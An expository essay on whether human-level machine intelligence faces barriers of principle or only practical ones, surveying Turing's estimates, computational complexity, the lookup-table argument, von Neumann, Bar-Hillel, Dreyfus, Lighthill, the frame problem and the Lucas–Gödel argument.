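# Whether human-level machine intelligence is hard in principle or only in practice

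## What it means for the difficulty to be one of principle

Human-level machine intelligence, which many authors call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is the ability of a machine to learn and do the range of mental work that an able adult can. People have hoped to build it since the first electronic computers ran in the 1940s. Some say it is difficult in principle, because no machine could do it, no feasible amount of calculation could achieve it, or the theory it needs is missing. Others say the obstacle was practical, because computing power cost too much, nobody would pay for the work, or the engineering was immature.

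Whether the difficulty is practical or one of principle affects what we should expect next. Money, labour or buyers can overcome a practical barrier, but no amount of spending on known methods will remove a barrier of principle. The dispute is older than the phrase "artificial intelligence", and one of its first participants worked out what it would take to build a machine with human-level intelligence.

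### Turing's estimate of the work

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether a digital computer could do well in an "imitation game", now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion bits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questions.

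Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive argument, but he offered a calculation. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He leaned towards the low end and supposed that most of this capacity was used for visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10^9 digits, half of what he gave as the capacity of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. A store of 10^7 digits was already practicable. Speed worried him less, because the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. Engineering would have to advance, but he thought it unlikely to fall short.

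The program still had to be written, so Turing called the problem "mainly one of programming". At his rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, about sixty workers might do the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. The arithmetic is correct, since sixty people writing a thousand digits every day for fifty years would produce about 1.1 × 10^9 digits.

Muehlenbein disputes the storage figure in *Artificial Intelligence and Neural Networks*. He takes Turing to have set the brain's storage equal to its number of neurons, calls this a big mistake, and cites an estimate of about 10^20 from the mathematician John von Neumann. A correction that large would make any plan to write the whole program by hand impractical. Turing already wanted a quicker method, and proposed writing a much smaller program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it.

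His phrase leaves open why the programming is slow. There may be so much to write that the obstacle is the cost of wages, or nobody may know what to write, in which case extra workers do not help. Distinguishing six kinds of barrier helps keep such cases apart.

### Six kinds of barrier

The strictest sense of difficulty in principle is impossibility for any machine. In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert hoped for a mechanical procedure that would decide the truth of any mathematical statement. Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no such procedure exists. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) explains that, for a fixed system of axioms, no mechanical procedure can sort all statements into those the system proves, disproves or leaves undecided. Faster computers would not help, because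 the proof covers every possible program. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued from Gödel's work that human mathematicians can do something no machine can.

An intractable problem is one that a program could solve, but only in a time that grows faster than any polynomial in the problem's size n, such as n^2 or n^3. A program can determine whether a statement has a proof of n symbols or fewer by checking every possible string of symbols, but with a two-symbol alphabet there are 2^n strings of length n. At n = 1,000, as Aaronson notes, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the program finishes. Nobody has shown whether a much faster method exists.

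A missing theory is a barrier that a new idea could remove. For example, testing whether a number is prime by trying every possible divisor takes time that grows exponentially with the number of digits, but mathematicians eventually found a method that needs only polynomial time. Before then, an observer could easily have mistaken the gap in their knowledge for intractability. Muehlenbein recounts that in 1948 von Neumann listed the lack of a logical theory of automata among the limits on artificial machines, along with the size and unreliability of their components.

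Turing's paper illustrates the three practical barriers: immature engineering, cost and weak demand. The Manchester computer of his day stored about 165,000 binary digits, and the machine he wanted needed a store some 6,000 times as large. This was an engineering problem, because the builders knew what a store was and had to make a much bigger one. The programming was a problem of cost, since it called for sixty programmers doing 3,000 years of skilled labour between them. The Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century and never completed, illustrates weak demand. Turing thought Babbage had all the essential ideas. The engine would have been faster than a human calculator, though about a hundred times slower than the Manchester machine, but it was not a very attractive prospect at the time. A machine made of wheels and cards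 was also expensive and hard to engineer, and real cases often mix these barriers.

Impossibility, intractability and a missing theory are barriers of principle. A missing theory counts as one because, if the known methods cannot produce the result, running them on more machines with more staff will not produce it either. Money can pay more people to look for the right idea, but nobody can draw up a budget and schedule for a discovery whose content is unknown, in the way Turing could for his sixty programmers. Unlike an impossibility, this barrier disappears once someone supplies the theory, and whatever difficulty is left belongs to engineering, cost or demand.

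### Deduction, search and the growth of cost

Much of the argument about machine intelligence depends on intractability, and deduction is the natural place to start examining it. A deductive procedure is a program that reaches conclusions by applying explicit rules to explicit statements. For example, it derives "Socrates is mortal" from "all humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human". Each step is trivial, but choosing the steps is hard. Turing pointed out that the rules permit a very large number of alternatives at every stage, and that the choice among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, though both reason soundly.

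A program without a good way to choose its next step must search, which means trying one sequence of steps after another until something works. With ten permitted moves at each step, there are a hundred sequences of two steps and ten billion sequences of ten. The combinatorial explosion is this exponential growth in the number of sequences a search must examine as the problem gets longer.

Computer scientists measure how the number of steps grows with n, the size of the problem. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n^2 steps, which is polynomial growth. Trying every string of n binary digits takes 2^n steps, which is exponential growth. At n = 10, the two counts are 100 and 1,024. At n = 100, they are 10,000 and about 1.3 × 10^30, and a machine taking a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to try every string.

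By convention, complexity theorists call polynomial-time methods efficient and exponential-time ones inefficient. Aaronson concedes that there are exceptions, since a method that takes 1.00000001^n steps would be far quicker in practice than one that takes n^10000. He defends the convention because it has very often matched practical experience, and because the line between polynomial and exponential stays the same under almost any change in the details of the computer.

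Many problems are intermediate cases, whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find. Anyone can quickly verify a completed sudoku, for example. P is the class of problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Generalised sudoku is NP-complete, and so is the search for a proof of at most n symbols. Nearly all complexity theorists assume that no fast method for NP-complete problems exists (P ≠ NP), but they have not proved it, and they have found formal reasons why large families of proof techniques cannot do so. Settling whether P ≠ NP therefore also requires a theory that we do not yet have.

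Turing liked to separate finding a proof from checking it. In a 1940 letter quoted in Numerico's *The New Machine*, he preferred hitting on a proof and then checking it to searching through lists of proofs. Gödel saw that much depended on this difference. In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses, he observed that a machine able to find proofs in time proportional to n or n^2 could replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

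NP-hardness describes how the computation needed to solve a problem grows across all its cases, and many individual cases can still be easy. It also does not imply that people can do something computers cannot. All the evidence suggests that the problems theorists call intractable, such as factoring enormous numbers, are at least as hard for people. Aaronson describes one way people could have an advantage. A standard logic program, given a long formula claiming that 1,001 pigeons fit into 1,000 holes with one pigeon to a hole, will try arrangement after arrangement for an exponential number of steps. A person sees at once why every arrangement must fail. To show that this is a barrier for machines, someone would have to define such "higher-level" patterns and explain why no efficient program could ever detect them.

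### The table of every conversation

A thought experiment about a very large table helps to narrow down what a barrier of principle could be. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) traces the idea to a remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy in 1956; the philosopher Ned Block gave it its best-known form in 1981. The table covers every conversation that could occur within, say, an hour. For each point at which the machine must speak, it contains one sensible reply, such as Block's fictional Aunt Bertha might give. The program then needs no intelligence, because it only looks up the conversation so far and types the reply stored beside it.

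McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, works through a sample table entry. The judge remarks on the sunshine, the machine answers that the forecast was for rain, and the judge admits to lying. The table stores a reply for that exact history, in which the machine says it has apparently passed the first part of the test. McDermott also adds a time for each character, so that the machine pauses convincingly over long division. Because every entry depends on the whole history, the table can behave as though it had learned something earlier in the conversation.

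Aaronson argues that no theorem about what machines can never compute will show that a machine must fail a test based on conversation. People judge one another after brief contact, so he sets a generous ceiling of 10^20 bits on any realistic exchange between two parties. A table of all exchanges up to that ceiling is finite, and a computer can in theory follow any finite table. His argument covers text, but *GAZP vs. GLUT* makes the same point about a table of all possible sense inputs and motor outputs, provided they are first divided into small enough units.

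The problem with the table is its size. If texts use only the 26 letters and a space, and stop at 1,000 characters (perhaps 170 words), there are 27^1000 of them, or about 10^1431, and each is a possible history that needs its own entry. *GAZP vs. GLUT* assumes twenty remarks of ten words each from an 850-word vocabulary and arrives at 7.6 × 10^585. Aaronson cites a cosmological limit of roughly 10^122 bits on any observable process. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes the table as a trade in which enough memory reduces the computing to a minimum, but the memory needed here is more than the universe can hold.

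Anyone who claims that human-level behaviour is out of reach for machines therefore has to argue about efficiency. According to Aaronson, they would have to claim that any program that passes the test must use an amount of time, memory or code that grows exponentially with the length of the test, so no program is much more efficient than the lookup table. He considers this neither trivially false nor trivially true, and he sees little hope of a proof while mathematicians cannot settle P ≠ NP. In a variant that he credits to Gil Kalai, an efficient program exists, but finding it would take exponential resources. Anyone who had the program could then easily simulate the brain, but people might never manage to write it.

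If every possible method needs exponentially growing resources, the difficulty is one of principle, even though it may look like a practical matter of quantity. Each additional character multiplies the size of the table by 27, so a civilisation with 27 times the resources could handle conversations only one character longer. Aaronson compares the gap to that between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. Lower prices and more factories cannot close a gap of that kind.

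All of this concerns how a machine behaves, and whether it would also understand anything is a separate question. Someone can deny that machines could understand and still accept that they could do all the work that people do. Block thought the lookup table had "the intelligence of a toaster". McDermott replies that it might be an optimised version of a working model of a mind, with whatever mental states that model had.

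### Training a neural network

A useful program has to produce good replies without storing them all, even in conversations that nobody listed beforehand. Neural networks are now the main way to build such programs. Their behaviour depends on numerical weights that are adjusted using examples, not on rules that someone writes for the task. The input is a list of numbers. Each unit in the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products, applies a simple fixed function and passes the result on. The units are arranged in many layers, and the last layer gives the answer.

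A network's weights start out more or less random, so its answers are worthless. Training corrects the weights in small steps. Suppose the next word in a passage is "mat", and an untrained language model, a network that will be trained to predict text, gives "mat" a probability of 0.02. A formula turns that probability into a measure of error called the loss. With the usual formula, minus the natural logarithm, the loss is about 3.9. The training program uses calculus to work out whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. If the probability of "mat" is then 0.05, the loss has fallen to about 3.0. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Developers usually then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems.

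Training is also a search, through possible settings of the weights, but it follows the slope of the loss instead of trying the settings one by one. In 1950 Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and he expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside the pupil. His 1948 report already contained a primitive version of this. The "unorganised machines" that Numerico describes made a random choice wherever their instructions ran out. A pleasure signal from the trainer made the choice permanent, and a pain signal cancelled it.

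Low loss on the training examples does not guarantee good performance on new ones. Because any finite set of examples fits many different rules, a learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some generalisations over others. The same kinds of barrier can arise here. Finding weights that work in unfamiliar situations might take a feasible amount of computing, an exponential amount, or a kind of network nobody has thought of yet.

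### What more money would do

Since the barriers differ in how they respond to spending, each implies something about what observers should see as budgets grow.

| Barrier | What to expect when money is added |
|---|---|
| Impossible for any machine | Some part of human-level performance stays out of reach at every budget and with every design. |
| Intractable | Each large multiplication of the budget buys a small, fixed extension. If the cost is 2^n, a thousandfold increase raises n by ten. |
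| Missing theory | Known methods improve at what they already do and stall elsewhere. A new idea then brings a jump, possibly at little expense. |
| Immature engineering | Progress comes after a delay, as parts and techniques improve, and the basic design survives. |
| Cost | The machine works once spending reaches a level that someone could have estimated beforehand. |
| Weak demand | Work speeds up when a buyer appears, without any new discovery. |

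These signs are harder to tell apart in practice. Intractability and a missing theory both appear as poor returns on known methods, and only the later arrival of a better method shows which was the cause. Fast improvement does not rule out a later barrier. A steady trend also has to track the right quantity. Scaling laws, for example, relate a network's prediction error to the resources devoted to it, but predicting text with less error is not the same as being able to do the full range of adult mental work.

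The disagreement is now largely about whether existing kinds of neural network will suffice, given more computing and data, or whether AGI requires fundamentally new approaches. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers directed and checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call this arguably the central disagreement in forecasting AGI. They treat how fast AGI would change the economy as a separate question. They expect the most informative evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, and from whether the gains carry over to tasks unlike those in training. If performance on such tasks levels off despite the extra computing, the case that AGI needs a new approach grows stronger. Both camps expect scores on standard tests to keep rising, so higher scores alone will not settle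 the disagreement.

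## The case that deduction cannot do what the brain does

The oldest argument for a barrier in principle is that rule-following machines are narrow and brittle, while the brain handles any subject with one flexible organisation. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), credits René Descartes with first asking whether a machine could imitate everything people do. Descartes thought it could not, because he saw reason as a "universal instrument" that serves in every situation, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He considered it "morally impossible", meaning impossible for all practical purposes, for one machine to hold enough arrangements for every occurrence in life. Three centuries later, electronic computers made it possible to quantify the comparison.

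### Size, reliability and a missing logic

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a talk given in Pasadena in September 1948, John von Neumann compared the largest computers with the human nervous system. A large computer had about 10^4 switching elements and the nervous system about 10^10 neurons, a million times as many. He traced the gap to the distance across which each component controls current, which is about a millimetre in a vacuum tube and about a thousandth of that in a nerve cell's membrane. A factor of 1,000 in length is a factor of a billion in volume, and the tube also used about a billion times as much energy. It switched somewhat over a thousand times faster, so it was about a million times less efficient. ENIAC, the American army's computer, weighed 30 tons and drew 150 kilowatts to handle twenty ten-digit numbers.

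Engineers could not simply shrink the parts, because metal parts placed close together can touch, short-circuit and stay broken, whereas a damaged nerve membrane usually repairs itself. A single error in a long calculation can ruin the result. A fast machine might perform 10^12 operations on one problem, so the chance of error on each had to be well below one in 10^12, but an excellent telephone relay failed about once in 10^9 operations.

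In the discussion after the lecture, von Neumann showed how design could make up for unreliable parts. Suppose a machine errs once in 10^10 operations. Over 10^12 operations it makes about 100 errors, and its answer is useless. If three such machines compare results after every operation and continue with any value that at least two of them share, they give a wrong answer or stop only when two err on the same operation. The chance of that on any one operation is 10^-20 for each of the three pairs, so the risk over the whole problem is 3 × 10^-8, or about one in 33 million. He attributed the poor materials to the state of technology and expected them to improve. Transistors did improve them, and a single chip can now carry tens of billions of switches, so size and reliability were practical barriers.

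He described the third limit as intellectual. In formal logic, concepts are all-or-none, and it matters only whether a conclusion follows in a finite number of steps, however many. A real machine has to finish in time, using parts that sometimes fail. He therefore wanted a logic that counted the steps in a chain of reasoning and allowed for errors, and he expected it to look more like thermodynamics than like existing logic. He thought that without such a theory, people were unlikely to build machines much more complex than those they had, and that an automaton as complex as the brain was inconceivable.

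Complexity theorists later learned to count the steps. The forecast failed, at least if complexity means the number of parts, because engineers made components so reliable that most designers could ignore errors. His contrast between how machines and organisms cope with error has lasted better. Computer builders made every fault conspicuous so that someone would stop the machine and fix it, while an organism keeps working as it repairs itself. Nerves can also encode numbers in a way that tolerates errors. A nerve that signals pressure fires faster as the pressure rises, so the number of pulses in a given time indicates the pressure. Expressing a number near a million by counting pulses takes about a million of them, while binary notation takes only about 20 digits, but one lost pulse hardly changes the number and one wrong digit can ruin it. Deductive procedures are similarly brittle, since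 one false premise can spoil everything the program derives from it.

Von Neumann's most important suggestion for this question was that the hard part of reproducing what the brain does might be describing it. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved that a finite network of idealised neurons can carry out any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously. Von Neumann thought this ended attempts to name a fully described function that no mechanism could perform. But a complete description may be hard to give. It is easy to describe how to recognise a triangle with straight sides, but the description gets longer and less clear about borderline cases if it must also cover triangles that have curved sides or gaps, or that are only suggested by shading. Recognising triangles is a tiny part of "visual analogy", the ability to see one thing as like another. Von Neumann thought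 it quite possible that the simplest description of this ability was the wiring of the visual brain itself.

If he was right, there is no shorter set of rules for a programmer to find. When the physiologist Ralph Gerard questioned him, he added that a network drawn up from a description of the brain's outward behaviour might be too large for the physical universe. The table of every conversation has the same difficulty. The real problem was to find a network that would fit inside a skull. This argument is a serious obstacle for anyone who starts from explicit rules, but it does not rule out a machine that acquires suitable wiring in some other way.

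### The box in the pen

Machine translation soon provided a simple example of knowledge that nobody had written down. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) imagined a story in which little John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen may be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to choose the second meaning. Every competent reader chooses it at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are.

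The mathematician Warren Weaver suggested in 1949 that enough neighbouring words would settle the meaning of any word. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for intelligent readers, who bring knowledge that the text does not contain. Associations between words do not replace that knowledge. A program that links "pen" with "inkstand" will choose the writing tool correctly in "The pen was in the inkstand" but wrongly in "The inkstand was in the pen".

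Bar-Hillel's colleagues first proposed giving the machine the missing knowledge. He called the universal encyclopaedia this would require "utterly chimerical", because people know an unlimited number of facts, although the Cyc project set out in 1984 to write something like it by hand. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People don't store all these facts but infer the ones they need. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might make the same inferences, but nobody had a serious scheme for getting it to make them when a person would. The difficulty therefore lies less in storing facts than in choosing which of their endless consequences to work out.

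He also warned against judging progress by the number of possibilities a program had eliminated. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. After a program has reduced them to about eighty, the remaining choices may take many times the effort of the earlier ones, and he expected a few per cent to resist every attempt. He recommended that a human editor finish the translation.

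Bar-Hillel showed that good translation needs knowledge of the world and that no method available in 1960 supplied it, which is evidence that a theory was missing. He also ruled out any "imaginable" program, which goes beyond this evidence because he had examined only the methods he could think of. The demonstration was an appendix to his survey *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, which also criticised the field's "overestimation of statistics", yet statistical learning later produced the best translation programs. Today's language models generally interpret "pen" in his example, "The box was in the pen", as a playpen. This alone proves little, because the example is so well known that their training text probably includes discussions of it.

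### What people do instead of searching

Dreyfus extended the complaint from translation to the whole field. In a paper for the RAND Corporation, he reviewed game playing, problem solving and translation, and found that work in each had succeeded quickly on simple tasks and then stalled. Work on pattern recognition had also stalled, without any easy early successes. He argued that people avoid the difficulties of search because they handle information in ways that programs do not.

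Dreyfus took his first example from a chess player thinking aloud. The player notices that an enemy rook is undefended, and only then works through possible moves. Working through moves one at a time, which Dreyfus calls "counting out", does not explain why the player looked at the rook. The computer scientists Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written a chess program, estimated that people consider fewer than 100 positions before moving, too few for the player to have found the rook by checking every piece. Dreyfus's explanation is that cues from all over the board make one area look promising, though the player doesn't examine any of them separately. He calls this "fringe consciousness".

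People also separate what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that planned its solutions to logic problems by ignoring minor details. They had sorted its twelve logical operations into eight "essential" and four "inessential" ones before it ran. Dreyfus objected that this sorting was the insight, and that the programmers had supplied it.

A third ability is to tolerate ambiguity. "Stand near me" may mean a few inches away when said to a child in a crowd, and a mile away when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos. The listener interprets the phrase only as precisely as the situation requires, whereas a program of the time needed a definite meaning before it could begin. All three abilities combine in what Dreyfus called "perspicuous grouping". For example, an art lover recognises an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne by its likeness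 to a typical one, even if no list of features fits every Cézanne.

He expected larger programs of the same sort to run into contradictions:

- **Endless facts.** A horse's age, jockey and past form usually guide a bet, but an allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between jockey and owner may decide the race. A program that checks every such possibility never finishes, and one that leaves some out will sometimes miss the one that matters.
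- **Endless planning.** A program that has to work out which facts are essential needs a further program to tell it what is essential in planning, and so on.
- **Circular definitions.** Whether a chess piece is in danger depends on the rest of the position, including whether a forced mate is possible, and that depends in turn on which pieces are in danger.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that people fail at the races too. A gambler who has never heard of the horse's allergy loses the bet, so a program that sometimes overlooks the deciding fact shares a human weakness. Papert accused Dreyfus of switching between two standards, ordinary human intelligence and a superhuman kind that never misses anything. He also distrusted the evidence from introspection. A clear blue sky looks continuous, although the eye registers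 it with separate receptors, and how chess feels to a player is weak evidence of how a brain or a program must play it.

Papert's most damaging objection was that Dreyfus treated the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking each entry. If the list is sorted, a program can compare the item with the middle entry, discard half the list and repeat, so it needs about 20 comparisons for a million entries. Papert also complained that Dreyfus never asked whether a computer a thousand or a million times as large would do better. By then Dreyfus had lost at chess to a program written by Richard Greenblatt.

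The circular definitions are less of a problem than they look. A program can start with a rough estimate of which pieces are in danger, use it to estimate everything else, then correct the first estimate and repeat, much as engineers solve equations in which each unknown depends on the others. The regress of planners ends if a programmer, or some process of learning, supplies a first rough sense of what matters. Papert showed that Dreyfus had not proved it impossible for a program to do this for everyday life, but Papert had no such program and left open how to build one.

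In 1972 Dreyfus expanded his case into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*. He now argued that intelligence depends on having a body, with needs and practical skills that people do not learn as rules. He had mentioned this view in 1965 without defending it. A review in The New York Review of Books said he opposed the principle that moving from simple problems to complex ones takes only more of the same. His opponents could reply that nobody had yet tested this principle on a much larger scale.

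### Counting lines in a chess game

In a 1973 report to the Science Research Council, which funded British academic research, the British applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed artificial intelligence programs that had worked on small problems or within narrow subjects. He argued that their methods did not carry over to larger problems, largely because of the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows too fast. Programs that did well usually relied on a good deal of knowledge that people had built in about the particular subject. The council cut its support for the field after the report.

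Chess shows the size of the problem. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking ahead ten half-moves, five by each side, gives 35^10 lines of play, or about 2.8 × 10^15. A machine that examined a million lines a second would need about 87 years to choose one move. Two more half-moves would multiply the work by 1,225.

Programs avoid most of this work. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level and is now considering another. If it finds that the opponent could reply by taking its queen for nothing, it can reject the second move without looking for even worse replies. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, always gives the same result as the full search. When the program looks at the best moves first, it has to examine only about 2 × 35^5 lines. A program can also use a heuristic, a rule of thumb for guiding a search, such as considering only moves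 that look plausible, at the risk of missing a good one.

| Method, looking ten half-moves ahead | Lines examined | Time at a million lines a second |
|---|---|---|
| Every legal move | 2.8 × 10^15 | 87 years |
| Alpha-beta pruning, best moves first | 1.1 × 10^8 | Under 2 minutes |
| Five plausible moves in each position | 9.8 × 10^6 | 10 seconds |

Dreyfus had classed checkers as an activity that programs could master and chess as one where they would make little headway. Papert considered this a difference of degree. He roughly estimated 7 legal moves in a checkers position and 30 in a chess position, so looking ten half-moves ahead gives 2.8 × 10^8 lines of play in checkers and 5.9 × 10^14 in chess. The same methods can prune both searches, and how much pruning each needs depends on the size of the computer.

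Lighthill defended his report in a televised debate with John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh. McCarthy answered that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that much of their work was about avoiding it. In a published review, he also complained that Lighthill's classification of the field left out its main scientific aim, the study of problem solving apart from industrial uses and the brain. Michie pointed to Freddy, his group's robot, which could pick parts out of a heap and assemble a toy.

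Lighthill's pessimism about chess eventually proved wrong. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with very fast, selective search. The search was still exponential. Even perfect pruning only reduces the work of considering 35 moves to that of considering about 6, and each further half-move multiplies the work again. But a program can beat every human player without searching to the end of the game. Exponential growth rules out perfect play by exhaustive search, but human-level intelligence doesn't require perfect play.

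Lighthill's point about built-in knowledge was stronger. Deep Blue's designers and the chess masters who helped them programmed it with criteria for a good position, and none of those criteria help a program translate Russian or run a household. Chess is also unusual in that its rules specify exactly what each move changes.

### Stating what does not change

Outside a game, a deductive procedure has to know what its actions leave alone. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty, the frame problem, in 1969. Suppose a robot knows three facts: the box is in the bedroom, the box is blue and the lamp is on. It can do two things, carry the box to the kitchen or paint it red. The programmer writes one rule for each action:

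1. After the robot carries the box to the kitchen, the box is in the kitchen.
2. After the robot paints the box red, the box is red.

After a robot carries a blue box to the kitchen, a child would say the box is still blue. The robot can't deduce this, because its two rules don't specify that carrying a box leaves its colour unchanged. It also can't deduce that the lamp is still on. Two actions and three facts make six pairs of an action and a fact. The action changes the fact in two of these pairs, and the programmer has to write four more rules to say that nothing changes in the others. A robot with 100 actions and 1,000 facts has 100,000 pairs, nearly all of which need such a rule.

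This growth is only multiplication, far slower than the explosion in chess. Logicians looked for a single rule to replace the long list. The obvious candidate was that things stay as they are unless something changes them, but this proved surprisingly hard to state. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described a case in which a person loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at someone. A program that assumes as few changes as possible may conclude that the victim dies. It may equally conclude that the gun became unloaded during the wait and the victim lived, since that involves no more changes. In 1991 Raymond Reiter gave a neat solution for many such cases, which was to list, for each fact, every action that can change it and assume that nothing else does. The robot then needs three rules, one for each fact.

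Reiter's method works only if someone can write a complete list. In a kitchen, fresh paint may rub off on the robot's gripper, or the lamp may share a plug with the kettle. People rarely think about such possibilities until they matter, and then they often think of the right one. The narrow problem of writing the rules compactly has good solutions, but the wider problem of knowing which possibilities deserve attention is the one Bar-Hillel encountered with his chairs.

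The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that this wider problem affects all general thought. He contrasted it with perception, which he believed works through specialised systems that ignore most of what a person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for instance, two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. When people decide what to believe, however, any belief may bear on any other. A fact about botany might count for or against a theory in astronomy if someone found the connection. The support for a belief also depends on the other beliefs around it, because people prefer a simple and coherent account, and nobody can tell how simple an account is from one statement alone.

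A deductive procedure takes each step based on the form of a few statements, so it has difficulty with thought that can draw on everything a person knows. If it checks all its stored information before every step, it gets stuck, and if it checks only a selection, it needs a good way to choose that selection. Fodor thought psychologists had made little progress on general thought for this reason, and he suspected that the more a mental process drew on everything a person knows, the less anyone would understand it.

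Fodor may have set the standard too high. He used science as his model of thought, and in science a whole community may take decades to notice that two subjects are connected. One person making an everyday decision misses most of the connections that exist, and a human-level machine would only need to find relevant facts about as often as people do. But people do find them remarkably often, and in 1983 nobody could explain how. Fodor showed that a theory of this ability was missing, but he did not show that such a theory is impossible.

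### Rules about the world and rules for calculating

The arguments from Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus and Fodor apply most strongly against one way of building a mind, in which people state what they know about boxes, pens and rooks as explicit rules and a program searches for what follows. The rules never cover enough cases, and the program has no good way to decide which rules matter. This is strong evidence, though not a proof, and it comes from people who tried the method on several different problems.

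A computer does not have to work by deduction from explicit rules about its task. Dreyfus accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, so a digital computer with enough memory and time could in theory solve the equations that describe it and produce the same behaviour. He dismissed the idea as impractical because nobody knew the equations and even the simplest reaction would take far too long to calculate. He also distinguished rules about chemistry from rules about the task, which helps his opponents. A computer simulating a chess player's brain would follow explicit rules about chemical reactions but contain none about chess pieces.

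The same holds for a neural network on an ordinary digital chip. Its program consists of exact instructions to multiply, add and adjust weights, and none of them mentions playpens. Papert observed that arguments from the exactness of computers rest on a pun, because the letter x is a definite symbol but can stand for an indefinite number. A machine can likewise follow exact rules while handling vague likenesses. Dreyfus quoted the engineer Claude Shannon, who had asked for a computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", and took this to call for a new kind of machine, but much of what Shannon wanted turned out to be possible with a new kind of program. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college, liken fringe consciousness to the patterns learned by AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. Its network processes the whole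 board at once and suggests promising moves without searching through lists.

To extend the case against explicit rules to all computers, someone would have to show that the brain does something no calculation can reproduce, or that every program able to match it would need an impossible amount of time, memory or training.

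## The case that no computer could have general intelligence

The best-known argument that minds do something no calculation can reproduce starts from a theorem about arithmetic. More recent arguments start from the physics of complex systems and from how living things keep themselves alive.

### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent mechanical system of proof can prove every truth of arithmetic. Suppose a system of axioms and rules, F, is strong enough for simple arithmetic and is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed how to construct a formula G that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, and so that G is false, which would make F inconsistent. F therefore cannot prove G, and since that is what G means, G is true.

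Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, drew a conclusion about minds:

1. A computer follows fixed rules, so it is a working version of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it has a formula G that the computer can never produce as true.
3. A person can see that G is true.
4. No computer is therefore a complete model of the mind.

Adding G to the computer's axioms does not help, because the enlarged system has a new formula of the same kind. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) looked back on the argument and explained that Turing's theorem about programs would have been easier to prove and applies directly to computers, but that Gödel's theorem also raises questions about truth.

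Turing had answered an argument of this kind in 1950. He granted that every particular machine has limits, but replied that nobody had proved people are free of them, and that people often give wrong answers too. He added that someone who exposes one machine's limits has beaten only that machine, and another may be cleverer.

The third step is the weakest. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that a person can prove only that if F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that F is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If F described all of a mathematician's reasoning, it would be far too long for her to inspect, and she would have no independent way to show that it is consistent. Mathematicians have misjudged much simpler systems.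 Gottlob Frege trusted the axioms he had published as a foundation for arithmetic until Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in them in 1902.

Lucas replied that people's contradictions are slips, which they correct when they notice them. An inconsistent formal system proves every statement, and people do not believe every statement. But a program can also withdraw a claim after it runs into a contradiction, which casts doubt on the first two steps as well. A computer follows exact rules for manipulating numbers, but the statements about arithmetic that it prints need not be the theorems of a consistent system. A program that sometimes guesses can print its own formula G and be right. Turing had remarked in a 1947 lecture that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

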